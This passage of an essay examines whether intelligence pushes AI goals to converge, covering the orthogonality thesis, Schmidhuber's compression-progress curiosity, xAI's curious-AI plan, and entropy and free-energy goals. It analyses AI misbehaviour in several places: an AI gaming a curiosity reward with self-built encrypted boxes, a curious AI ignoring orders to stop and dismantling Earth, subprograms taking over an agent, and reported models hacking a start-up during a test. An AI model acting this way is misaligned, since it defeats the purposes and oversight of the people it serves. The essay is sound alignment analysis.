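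One of Taylor's arguments starts from bounded rationality, which means reasoning with limited computing power. An agent with little intelligence can't work out everything its preferences imply, so they will often be inconsistent. It might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps it would have its original drink and three pennies less. More intelligent agents should tend to remove such cycles, so their values change as they become more intelligent.

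Ten outcomes make 45 pairs. If an agent can prefer either member of each pair, there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible patterns of preference. Only 3,628,800 of these are consistent rankings, so becoming consistent rules out all but about one pattern in ten million. That is a very large effect of intelligence on values. But any of the ten outcomes can still come first, and the exact opposite of every remaining ranking also remains. This supports Taylor against diagonality. It is weaker evidence against strong orthogonality, because becoming consistent doesn't favour any particular goal.

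Another argument uses *logical induction*, an algorithm that estimates the probabilities of mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It works like a betting market. A growing number of programs bet on statements, a theorem prover settles the bets it can, and the market's prices serve as probabilities. Some statements are undecidable, meaning that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove them. Their probabilities don't have to approach any particular value, so two markets could assign different probabilities to the same statement forever. Each market still adjusts these probabilities over time to fit the others it assigns. Taylor suggests that if some of the statements were about how good various outcomes are, the algorithm's values would change in the same way as it kept running, but they wouldn't have to end up matching another market's values.

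A commenter replied that if the best way to pursue a goal depends on an undecidable statement, then the goal is simply hard to pursue. The strong thesis, as Yudkowsky states it, already makes an exception for such goals. This reply seems good when the agent is uncertain about how to achieve its goal, but it is less convincing when the agent is uncertain about what its goal requires, as the diamond maximiser was about carbon-14.

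Taylor also points to the "warp" involved in translating a goal into a new ontology, and to cases in which a program inside an agent takes the agent over. For example, a search through billions of possible programs might find one with its own goals, which then manipulates the larger system. One commenter is confident that agents could build something like an immune system against such programs. An agent would then leave itself open to a takeover only if it knew that something close to its values would still be pursued, so its values shouldn't shift much. The commenter concludes that at least the weak orthogonality thesis survives Taylor's arguments.

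Taylor's rough guess is that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off", or almost diagonal, though Taylor admits it is unclear what question this answers. The same commenter suspects the angle is more like 60 degrees. If these angles worked as they do in statistics, 3 degrees would mean a correlation of 0.999 and 60 degrees a correlation of 0.5, but nobody has said what to measure. Taylor's arguments don't seem to support the smaller number. They explain why values might move, and logical induction in particular gives a reason to expect some differences to last forever.

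Another commenter asked whether obliqueness changes much in practice, since it still matters which values superintelligences have as long as they don't all end up with the same ones. Taylor answered that it matters less than before, because people have less influence over the result and whatever survived would be a translation of human values, not the original.

### Whether an AI would reject its own goal

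Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, disputes the argument that an AI will keep its final goal because changing it would make the goal harder to achieve. He calls this the *finality argument* and thinks it wrongly separates an agent's goal from its understanding of the world. Even a precise technical definition of a paperclip depends on scientific theories. It might give the clip's length in metres, and the definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and seconds. If the theories behind those terms turned out to be wrong, the AI would have to reinterpret its goal.

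This is right in principle, but the reinterpretation may be trivial. For example, existing rulers were still usable after the metre was redefined in 1983. Totschnig admits that his view of how far an AI's interpretation would shift is speculative.

Totschnig has more confidence in a second argument, which he calls incontrovertible. He argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some higher value supports it, so it would adopt only goals that its own values supported. But this assumes that the AI cares whether its goals have such support. An AI might understand that nothing justifies making teacups and go on making them, just as a football fan can admit that no deeper value favours their team and still support it.

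Even if Totschnig is right, his argument doesn't show that AIs would adopt survival and resources in particular as final goals. He expects an AI to change its original goal whether values come from the objective world, reason, the agent's evolution or the agent's own will. But if they come from each agent's own will, different AIs could choose entirely different values. Totschnig concludes that we needn't fear a paperclip maximiser, and that we can't hope to control a superintelligence either.

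Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, agrees that it is hard to imagine something both superintelligent and so rigid about paperclips, but doubts that this proves it can't exist. Dennis still expects AIs to change their goals, because no agent has a perfect model of the world, and even one that would never knowingly change its utility function might do so by mistake. If an AI has a one-in-a-million chance of damaging its goal each time it modifies itself, the chance that it has done so at least once after a million modifications is about 63 per cent. But such mistakes are no more likely to make survival or intelligence the new goal than saucers.

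### Competition and understanding

Random mistakes could still lead to the same few goals if AIs with those goals outcompeted the others. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* compares an AI's original goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which the slightest puff of wind will eventually knock over. The essay argues that an AI that didn't spend resources on making useless paperclips would survive better than its rivals and eventually replace them.

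Suppose two AIs start with equal resources, and each year both double whatever they reinvest. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 1 per cent of its resources on paperclips each year and reinvests the rest. After 100 years, the paperclip maker owns about 27 per cent of their combined resources. This happens even if neither AI changes its goal or learns any physics.

Selection and refinement therefore lead to different predictions. If refinement changes goals, a single AI with no rivals and no copies should lose interest in paperclips as it learns physics. If selection changes them, that AI will keep its goal, while a population of competing AIs could shift towards growth even if their world models never improved.

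Selection also has less effect on a patient paperclip maker, which can reinvest everything now and make its paperclips at the end. Until then it behaves exactly like its rival, so competition can't favour either. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* replies that even a patient AI has extra work to do. It must keep paperclips as its final goal after discovering that it wants them only because of an accident of training, and refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. The essay argues that its rivals can adapt more freely.

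These disadvantages may be real, but they have limited time to add up. An AI that started with a single atom and kept doubling would own all the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe after about 266 doublings. If it lost a millionth of its resources at each doubling because of its loyalty to paperclips, it would end up less than 0.03 per cent behind its rival. If it lost 1 per cent each time, it would end up with about a fifteenth as much as its rival. Competition over a fixed stock of matter could last much longer, and then even tiny losses might be important.

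It is also unclear whether competition would favour intelligence. A commenter on the essay notes that ants are very successful and suggests that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying AIs might beat very clever ones. The essay's author replies that ants aren't competing with people to control the universe, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. That may be true of ants, which evolve slowly, but the commenter was imagining software that copies itself quickly and takes useful mechanisms from its competitors. An AI that loved thinking for its own sake would also use up resources whenever it worked on questions whose answers didn't help it grow.

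*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) makes the more modest claim that logic and physics prevent agents from keeping goals that undermine themselves. This is surely right about an AI that wants to destroy itself as soon as possible. But it doesn't rule out wanting teacups, which an AI can do for as long as it exists.

The most serious problem for the selection argument is that one AI might defeat all its rivals early and then protect its goal. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this the real crux. It answers that ruling alone would still be very hard, because the winner would have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it can't fully predict. That gives the winner a good reason to keep improving its intelligence, but it could do so while keeping an arbitrary final goal, such as making paperclips.

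## Curiosity: understanding the universe as a final goal

A better understanding of the world sounds like the least threatening of the aims that help with almost any goal, and some people would like AIs to want it for its own sake. When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he hoped that an AI whose goal was to understand the universe would keep people around because they are interesting. This hope assumes that curiosity is useful to any agent, that it becomes a final goal, and that a curious agent would treat people well. An AI could find knowledge useful without wanting it for its own sake, or want it for its own sake and still treat people badly.

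### A goal that profits from new physics

The claim about usefulness is the easiest to support. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argues that a short explanation of the past usually captures some regularity that will continue. Any intelligent system with goals for the future therefore has a reason to compress its record of what it has sensed and done. Curiosity isn't always useful, since gathering information can be dangerous or take a lot of resources, and Schmidhuber says he is ignoring the possibility that it might "kill the cat".

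He also gives a definition of curiosity that a machine could use. The agent stores its whole history of actions and sensory inputs, and a learning program keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Let *h* be the history so far, *p*ₜ the agent's old compressor and *p*ₜ₊₁ its improved one, and let C(*p*, *h*) be the number of bits that compressor *p* needs to encode *h*. The agent's reward for curiosity is the number of bits it has saved:

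r = C(*p*ₜ, *h*) − C(*p*ₜ₊₁, *h*).

Both compressors have to encode the same history. Otherwise new data would make the total longer, and the agent would seem to get worse even while it was learning.

Suppose an agent has a million measurements of falling apples, each of which takes 10 bits to store. It then discovers a law of gravity that takes 2,000 bits to write down and leaves small errors that take 3 bits per measurement. It now needs 3,002,000 bits instead of 10 million, so its reward is the 6,998,000 bits it saved. If it drops more apples, the law already covers them, so the agent gets almost no further reward.

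The agent is rewarded for getting better at compressing its history, not for having a compact one. An agent that sat in the dark could compress its history almost completely, but would soon have nothing left to improve. An agent watching white noise would never improve. Schmidhuber says both would be bored, and that people similarly prefer an unfamiliar but learnable song to one they have just heard ten times or one that sounds random to them.

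This goal seems as safe from ontological crises as any final goal could be. Its formula mentions only the agent's inputs and actions and the lengths of programs. It doesn't refer to atoms, people or anything else that might turn out not to exist, so a new theory of physics can't leave it undefined. Relativity left the agent with the two lamps unsure what its goal meant, but a curious agent would earn a reward for learning it.

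### Boxes that keep secrets

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference about advanced AI, Schmidhuber proposed gains in compression as the best and most moral utility function for an AI. He expected it to motivate science and art. In the Q&A, Yudkowsky suggested that it would instead motivate an AI to build boxes that encrypt a very regular stream of data, show the AI the result, and later reveal the key.

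Suppose each box picks a random key of 256 bits and uses a standard cipher to encrypt eight million zeros. To anyone without the key, the output looks like noise. There are about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible keys, so an AI that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 2 × 10⁵¹ years, on average, to find the right one. It therefore stores all eight million bits. Then the box displays the key, which adds another 256 bits to the history. Now the AI can replace the whole stream with the key and a program for the cipher. If that program takes 10,000 bits, the AI's reward is

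8,000,256 − (256 + 10,000) = 7,990,000 bits.

The AI gains even more from the next box, because it already has the cipher program. It needs only the new key, so it saves 8,000,000 bits. The key has to be hidden from the AI at first, since an AI that knew it in advance could predict the stream and would make no progress.

Real science can't match this reward. As long as the AI's compressor never makes data longer than its raw form, the AI can't save more bits over its lifetime than it receives, and each box after the first earns it 99.997 per cent of that limit. Much of what a telescope delivers is either data that the AI can already predict or noise that it never will. Schmidhuber estimates that a human lifetime lasts about 3 × 10⁹ seconds and that a brain could store about 10⁵ bits of sensory input per second, or 3 × 10¹⁴ bits in total, so even someone who perfectly explained everything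 they had ever seen and heard could hardly save more than that. An AI that read one box per second would save as many bits in about 14 months.

The AI knows exactly how the boxes work, because it built them, and after the first one it learns only random keys. Schmidhuber's examples of science and art do earn some reward, and they would look like what the formula favours if he compared them only with doing nothing. But an AI that maximises the formula will compare them with everything else it could do. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) says that people new to the problem of making AI beneficial often propose a simple design that is supposed to be enough. He recommends having AIs learn human values in detail instead.

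### Whether a better definition escapes the problem

Schmidhuber had already replaced one definition of curiosity because of a similar flaw. His first curious agents, in 1990, earned a reward whenever their predictions were wrong. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing static, which it will never learn to predict. From 1991 he rewarded improvement in prediction instead, so static earned the agent nothing. An agent can still collect this reward from the encrypted boxes, because their noise becomes predictable on schedule.

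He also describes a measure of compression that accounts for running time by adding the logarithm of the number of steps a program takes. But decrypting eight million bits is quick, so this would change the reward for a box by only a few bits.

Rewarding *information gain* does more. The agent assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses, and its reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its probabilities after an observation and those before it. Active inference, a theory of brains and behaviour, includes a similar term for seeking information. If the hypotheses are about which key a box used, the agent can expect to gain at most 256 bits from the box, instead of eight million. The reward available to the agent therefore depends on which hypotheses are in the set.

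| What earns the reward | Reward from one box | What the agent might do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | About 8,000,000 bits | Watch static |
| Compression progress | About 8,000,000 bits | Nothing much better |
| Information about which key a box used | At most 256 bits | Build boxes that show only their keys |
| Information about any fact at all | About 8,000,000 bits | Read long lists of coin flips |
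| Information about the basic laws of physics | 0 | Run real experiments until it knows the laws |

The last of these comes closest to what people mean by wanting to understand the universe, but the reward eventually runs out. If the agent's initial uncertainty about the laws amounts to 1,000 bits, it can expect to earn at most 1,000 bits, however long it exists. Once the reward runs out, the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. Its designer also has to specify what counts as a basic law, and a theory with a different ontology might not contain laws of the expected kind. The goal would then face the same problem as the goal of making diamonds.

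One could instead keep the formula for compression progress and exclude any regularity that the AI itself created. But then the AI has to trace the causes of its data, so the goal no longer depends only on inputs and program lengths. The AI might also get around this exclusion by having someone else build the boxes.

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) gives the newest version of Schmidhuber's definition, in which something is interesting to the extent that a system can expect further compression progress from it. They adopt this version because measuring progress afterwards doesn't help a system decide what to study next. They prove that, under their assumptions, the expected progress falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough. The definition is meant for systems that have to choose their own training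 data, and it is useful for that. As a final goal, it would have the same flaw as before, because an AI that has seen a thousand boxes reveal their keys on time has every reason to expect progress from the next one.

A good definition of curiosity may still be possible. Humans are curious, and they mostly don't spend their lives decrypting zeros. But people also want many other things, and they get bored in ways that the formula doesn't capture. A definition that made an AI curious about the things that interest people would probably have to include much of what makes those things interesting to people, and then it would no longer be the simple, universal goal that made curiosity attractive.

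### Wanting to know without loving discovery

An agent can do the useful work of curiosity without having it as a final goal. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it can instead calculate the *value of information*. This is the expected utility of the best action after learning something, minus the expected utility of the best action without it. Suppose an AI that makes teacups notices an oddly coloured patch of ground. It thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the patch hides enough clay for a million extra teacups, and digging would cost as much as making 200. The expected gain is

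0.001 × 1,000,000 − 200 = 800 teacups,

so the AI digs. If digging cost 2,000 teacups, it would leave the patch alone, however mysterious it looked.

An obvious objection is that many discoveries turn out to be useful in ways nobody could have estimated. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI can learn this from history too. It could notice that strange noises are often worth investigating, and discoloured soil only when checking it takes little effort. It could also set aside some time for apparently pointless questions and adjust that time based on the results. They also doubt that human curiosity works especially well, since people were long satisfied with the idea that Thor throws lightning bolts, and the equations that properly explain lightning often bore students.

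Schmidhuber's own case for building in curiosity is mostly about saving computation. He says in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) that an agent without external rewards should learn how the world works in the hope that this will later help it gain some. He accepts that an ideal learner would discover any benefits of curiosity by itself. But real agents have limited computing power and their rewards may be rare, so he thinks designers should build curiosity in. He cites experiments in which rewarding curiosity helped agents collect external rewards faster.

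This is a good reason for a designer to give an inexperienced agent a taste for discovery, but a much weaker reason for an agent that already understands its situation to acquire one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare acquiring it to taking a drug that would make you feel delighted whenever you opened a car door. Opening car doors helps you get to the shops, but the drug wouldn't make you any better at shopping, and you might end up standing in the car park opening and closing the door.

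They add that even an AI that started with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. That depends on the kind of drive. If the AI only has a habit of exploring, it may well improve the habit. But if it wants discoveries for their own sake, it has the same reason to keep that goal as a paperclip maximiser has to keep its own. So curiosity could be a stable final goal even if AIs with other goals don't converge on it.

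Training might also produce curiosity directly. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. Curiosity seems quite likely to arise this way if engineers often reward a system for exploring. But the cause would be the training and not a better world model, as with the agent that came to value keys.

Even if many AIs came to value knowledge for its own sake, they wouldn't necessarily want the same outcome. Herrmann and Schmidhuber stress that how interesting something is depends on what a particular learner already knows. An AI that has mastered chemistry will get nothing from a chemistry textbook that another AI finds fascinating. Under Schmidhuber's formula, each AI also cares only about saving bits when compressing its own history. Two AIs with the same formula could therefore fight over the materials for boxes,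 just as a paperclip maker and a teacup maker would fight over atoms.

### Whether a curious AI would keep people

These arguments don't cover Musk's proposal, because xAI could try to make an AI curious on purpose. In a public discussion in 2023, he said that a "maximally curious" AI trying to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity", since humanity is much more interesting than its absence. He added that the Earth is "vastly more interesting than Mars". He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use, and he worried that such a morality might flip to its opposite.

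Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their research usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. It might also lose interest in human flourishing. Scientists have occasionally raised colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen, then went back to less pleasant experiments.

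Musk's comparison with Mars is also the wrong one for an AI that can rearrange matter. Such an AI will compare people with the most interesting thing it could make from the same resources, though it may well find them more interesting than bare rock. If watching a person gave the AI 1,000 bits of compression progress every second, which seems generous over a whole lifetime, it would get 10 bits per joule, since a person uses about 100 watts. A chip that used one watt to run one encrypted box per second would give it eight million bits per joule.

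A less artificial version of curiosity would treat people better than this, at least for a while. Life on Earth is the product of about four billion years of evolution, and the AI might never be able to recover what it destroyed. It also can't predict which questions it will investigate later. These are good reasons not to wipe out a species before studying it, but only because doing so would lose information. Alexander suggests that an AI might satisfy its curiosity by scanning everyone, running simulations that take little compute, and taking the Earth apart. The goal doesn't require it to leave people free, or to keep more of them than it needs for a good sample.

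Alexander also doubts that anyone could train an AI to have the right kind of curiosity. Suppose engineers reward it for uncovering Mayan cities and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. The AI might end up wanting to know the position of every atom in the solar system. This goal would lead it to do what the engineers reward in training, but a powerful AI could achieve it most easily by emptying the solar system. Or the AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would give it more to keep track of.

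xAI's chatbot Grok provides some evidence about how hard it is to train or instruct an AI to have a particular aim. According to *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, also by Yudkowsky and Soares, the company told Grok in 2025 not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic accusations. Musk said it had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", and that the trouble lay deeper than its instructions. He proposed training new versions on cleaned-up data. This failure involved a line of instructions to a chatbot, so it reveals little about what a superintelligent Grok would want. But it does show that asking for truthfulness isn't enough to get it. Yudkowsky and Soares think success would be no better for people, because happy, healthy and free humans are not an efficient way of producing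 truths.

Musk has kept building AI while acknowledging the danger. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) covers an interview he recorded the day before OpenAI revealed that some of its models had hacked a start-up during a security test. In August 2026 he explained why his company had to build powerful AI before others did, but Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, found the explanation impossible to follow. Building it first would make people safer only if his company could give its AI better goals than its competitors would, and Grok's record so far is not encouraging.

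Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, since its owner could order it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. An AI whose final goal was curiosity would have a reason to ignore the order to stop.

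## Entropy, free energy and complexity as final goals

Some writers hope for a goal that, unlike curiosity, would not have to be designed or trained into an AI because physics already favours it. They have suggested keeping as many futures open as possible, reducing a measure of surprise called free energy, or increasing the complexity and energy use of life. If nature tended toward one of these, an AI that understood nature well enough might adopt it instead of a goal such as making paperclips.

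This hope depends on treating a law as if it were a goal. A physicist can describe water running downhill as reducing its potential energy, but an engineer who pumps water up into a tower breaks no law, and learning about gravity gives her no reason to stop. Everything an agent does obeys the laws of physics, whatever its goal, so those laws can't favour one goal over another. An agent can fail to pursue a goal, so something has to cause it to adopt that goal.

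### Keeping futures open

Ordinary entropy depends on how many microscopic arrangements a system could have now. In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer count the paths it could follow from now on. For a system in state X, looking ahead for a time τ, they define the *causal path entropy* as

S(X, τ) = −*k* ∫ P(*x*(*t*) | X) · ln P(*x*(*t*) | X) D*x*(*t*),

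where *x*(*t*) is a possible path, P is its probability and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The integral covers every path that starts at X. They then imagine a force that pushes the system toward states with more of this entropy:

F = T · ∇S,

where T sets the strength of the push.

If all the paths are equally likely, S is *k* times the logarithm of their number. Suppose an agent in de Blanc's corridor of five squares must step left or right each turn and can't walk through the end walls. Over four turns it has 12 possible paths from the middle square, 9 from the squares on either side of the middle, and 6 from each end. The force therefore pushes it toward the middle.

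Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems. A particle in a box moved to the centre. A cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it there, because a pole can fall from upright to any other angle. The other two simulations imitated tests of animal intelligence. In one, a large disc that was too big to enter a tube knocked a small disc into it, which freed another disc inside. In the other, two discs in separate compartments pulled the two ends of a string at the same time, which brought an object within reach. Nobody had given the discs these tasks as goals. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that the force that drove these simulations might be the basis of a general, "potentially universal", model of adaptive behaviour.

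Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2013), a psychologist and a computer scientist, replied in the *New Yorker* that this physics is "make-believe". A real gas particle is equally likely to be anywhere in its box, and no physical law makes an unaided cart balance a pole. The science writer Philip Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, defends the paper as a "what if" exercise, since physicists often invent rules to see what would follow. He is more critical of a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's company, which describes software that can earn money trading stocks without being told to. Ball's defence of the paper seems fair, but it doesn't support the convergence claim. The discs behaved as they did because the researchers added a force that doesn't act on real discs.

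The force may not even explain the simulations. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, calculates the path entropy for systems of this kind when time advances in small steps. Each step's contribution depends only on the strength of the random noise. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, the entropy is the same from every starting point, so the force is zero. Walls that absorbed particles could change this, much as the corridor's walls remove possible steps, but in the simulations everything bounced off the walls. Kappen allows that variables hidden from the agent might explain the tool use and the cooperation, but not the particle or the pole.

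His formula also shows that path entropy can be a poor measure of freedom. When noise is stronger in some places than in others, the force pushes the agent toward the noisiest place, where many paths are possible but the agent doesn't necessarily control which one it takes.

### Options as a goal and as a means

Even if path entropy measured an agent's options correctly, an agent that wanted only to have options would have no reason to use them. Suppose it has ten lengths of wire, each of which it can permanently make into a clip, a hook or a spring. While the wire is uncut, 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sets of products are possible, but after it has made ten clips only one is, so it would leave the wire uncut. Marcus and Davis make the same objection with apes, which prefer grapes to cucumbers and take the grapes at once to eat them. People also deliberately close off options when they marry, which needn't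 be unintelligent.

The goal also changes with the time horizon τ, and physics doesn't determine that value. An agent that looks an hour ahead might walk into a large hall whose doors will lock at nightfall, while one that looks a year ahead would stay outside. Marcus and Davis add that someone has to decide what counts as an option in each situation, and that the agent's behaviour depends on that decision.

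Tarsney's theorem suggests that extra options are useful to almost any agent as a means to its goals. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent maximising any utility function will also try to reduce its competitors' options. But a paperclip maker will give up options whenever that produces more paperclips. Tegmark listed causal entropy among the goals definable in physical terms, and Human Iterations named it as a possible endpoint for drifting values. Neither gives a mechanism that would make an agent value options more than what it can do with them.

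Wissner-Gross and Freer do suggest one mechanism, that agents driven by causal entropy might survive better in a changing environment. This would select between agents, so none of them would have to change its goal. Researchers can also build such agents on purpose. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes simulated agents that estimate the path entropy at their location and move toward higher values, and reports that populations of them form spatial patterns.

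### Free energy as a measure of surprise

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free-energy principle* has a stronger claim to cover every agent. Free energy here measures how badly an agent's model and beliefs account for what it senses. According to *How Stress Can Change Our Deepest Preferences*, all systems that maintain themselves, from thermostats and viruses to people, look as if they are driven to minimise it.

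Let *o* be an observation and *s* its hidden cause. The agent's model assigns a probability *p*(*s*) to each cause in advance, and a probability *p*(*o* | *s*) to the observation if that cause is present. Let *q*(*s*) be what the agent believes about the cause after the observation. The *variational free energy* is

F = D(*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s* | *o*)) − ln *p*(*o*),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that de Blanc also used. The first term measures how far the agent's belief is from the one it should have reached by the rules of probability. The second is the *surprise*, which is large when the model gave the observation a low probability. One can also write the same quantity as

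F = D(*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s*)) − E[ln *p*(*o* | *s*)],

with the average taken over *q*. Here the first term, called *complexity*, measures how far the agent has moved from its earlier belief. The average in the second term is the *accuracy*, or how well the new belief explains the observation.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a box contains paperclips. It expects a box of paperclips to rattle 90 per cent of the time when shaken, and any other box to rattle 10 per cent of the time. It shakes the box and hears a rattle. If it keeps its old belief, the complexity is zero but the accuracy is poor, and F is 1.86. If it raises its estimate to 69 per cent, as it should, F falls to 1.35. Changing its beliefs further can't lower F, because 1.35 is the surprise of hearing the rattle, −ln 0.26. To lower F further, the agent has to act so that its future observations are less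 surprising.

### The dark room

An animal that acted only to reduce surprise could make its senses almost perfectly predictable by finding a dark, quiet room and never leaving, which doesn't seem like how animals live. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this problem as a conversation, in which Christopher Thornton, speaking for information theory, sets out a dilemma. If an agent measures surprise from raw sensory data, the free-energy theory predicts that it will go to the dark room. If it can measure surprise against any interpretation of the data, the theory avoids that prediction but seems true by definition.

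Friston answers that surprise always depends on a model. The entropy of the sensory signals *s* alone, H(*s*), is very low in a dark room, but an agent minimises its average surprise given its model *m*, H(*s* | *m*). An agent's model might give darkness a probability of one in a thousand at any moment and divide the rest equally among eight ordinary daylight scenes. The agent would then have about 10 bits of surprise per moment in the dark and about 3 bits in daylight, so it would leave. Friston points out that there are cave animals that expect darkness. One that expects it 99 per cent of the time would have about 0.01 bits of surprise per moment in the dark, so it would stay.

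This answers the objection about behaviour, but only by accepting the other half of Thornton's dilemma. Friston says that dark-room agents "can only exist if they can exist", and that the tautology is deliberate, like the one in natural selection. He sees the principle as a characterisation of the living things there are, "not a mechanism or magic recipe for life". The philosopher Andy Clark, the third speaker, worries that it is "a little bit too accommodating", because it fits an enormous range of lifestyles and kinds of mind. That may disappoint a scientist who wants to explain the human mind, but it is a much bigger problem for the convergence claim, since a principle that fits every way of living can't draw agents toward one of them.

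### Whether free energy makes agents curious

Later versions of the theory add planning. An agent compares plans by their *expected free energy*, which it tries to make as low as possible. For a single step, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write it roughly as

G = −E[ln *p̃*(*o*)] − E[D(*q*(*s* | *o*) ‖ *q*(*s*))].

The distribution *p̃*(*o*) assigns high probability to the observations the agent prefers, so the first term is low when a plan leads to them. The second term subtracts the agent's expected information gain about hidden causes, which is also the reward under one definition of curiosity. Suppose the agent is in a dark room with a light switch, the room could have any of eight equally likely layouts, and the agent has no preference for light or darkness. Switching on the light would reveal the layout and so lower G by ln 8, or about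 2.1, so the agent switches it on.

Millidge and colleagues show that this term doesn't follow from the free-energy principle, which removes one reason to think that curiosity might be universal. They extend variational free energy to the future in what they consider the most natural way, and the result discourages exploration because it still penalises changes of belief. Subtracting the information gain from that quantity gives expected free energy. The subtraction may be a sensible choice for a designer, but an agent could minimise free energy in the more direct sense and avoid learning anything it didn't need to.

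The dark-room debate also depends on this choice. *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) answers a new version of the dark-room objection by arguing that minimising prediction error over the long term "naturally prescribes" the curiosity that gets agents out of dark rooms. It identifies this long-term error with expected free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, who also co-wrote *Curious Inferences*, showed in a separate paper that expected free energy isn't the only way to extend free energy into the future.

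### An agent that expects paperclips

Preferences enter the formula as expectations. An agent that prefers warmth has a model in which it is probably warm, and it acts to make this true. So an agent that expects to see a paperclip 99 per cent of the time can minimise expected free energy by making paperclips, and one that expects teacups can do so by making teacups.

A designer can express any goal about a finite list of observations in this way. Take a utility function U(*o*) and set

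*p̃*(*o*) = e^U(*o*) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then −ln *p̃*(*o*) = ln Z − U(*o*). Since ln Z is the same for every observation, minimising the first term of G means maximising expected utility. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls expected free energy "a fairly universal objective function". That is true in the sense that a blank cheque is universal, because the amount depends on whoever fills it in.

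All these agents share the information term, but a designer can make an agent's curiosity as weak as they like relative to its other goals. For the agent that expects paperclips 99 per cent of the time, seeing a paperclip rather than anything else is worth ln 99, the same as learning which of 99 equally likely objects is in a sealed box. If the designer raises the expectation to 99.9999 per cent, seeing a paperclip is worth about three times as much as that discovery.

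Lundh's (2026) review, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, quotes a similar point from the textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, who write that all creatures minimise free energy but behave in "different, sometimes opposite ways" because their models differ. Lundh also doubts that a bacterium has beliefs about what is likely to happen to it, and holds that statements about what should happen don't reduce to statements about what does.

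If we treat preferences as expectations, evidence might change an agent's goals, as it changes ordinary expectations. Suppose the agent treats its 99 per cent expectation of seeing a paperclip as if it had already looked 100 times and seen 99. After 900 further looks without a paperclip, it would expect to see one only about 10 per cent of the time, and would hardly bother to make any. Agents that revised all their preferences this way would come to want whatever their surroundings already contained, so two of them in the same place might well converge.

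But the theory doesn't treat preferences as open to revision in this way. The textbook says that an agent's model can't only mimic the world, because the agent would then drift along with it and fall apart. The model also has to specify the conditions in which the agent can exist. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* uses aversion to low blood sugar as an example of an expectation that natural selection can build in. A person who got used to low blood sugar would soon die. An artificial agent could hold its expectation of paperclips just as firmly.

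Learning better physics wouldn't necessarily change the expectation either. In the usual version, *p̃* covers observations, so the goal concerns the agent's own sensory input and still applies after a change of ontology, but pictures of paperclips would satisfy it. Millidge and colleagues note that some recent work defines preferences over hidden states instead. An agent with such preferences could want real paperclips, but it would need a way to carry those preferences into a new ontology, as the diamond maximiser did.

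### Noise, coffee and fossils

People often say that a rainforest is more valuable than a car park because it is more complex. If complexity had a precise definition, an AI could maximise it without knowing what humans like. The best-known definition is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string of bits. A million zeros have very low complexity, since a program can print "0" in a loop. A million coin flips almost certainly have no pattern to exploit, so the program has to contain the whole list.

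Nearly all strings are, like the coin flips, almost incompressible. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. An AI whose goal was to maximize Kolmogorov complexity would therefore fill its memory with random bits and replace the rainforest with something like hot gas.

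Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, look for a measure of complexity that is low for both order and noise, and high only in between. They model cream mixing into coffee. The initial state, with the cream on top, and the final uniform mixture are both easy to describe, but tendrils form in between. Entropy rises throughout, while the interesting structure appears and then disappears.

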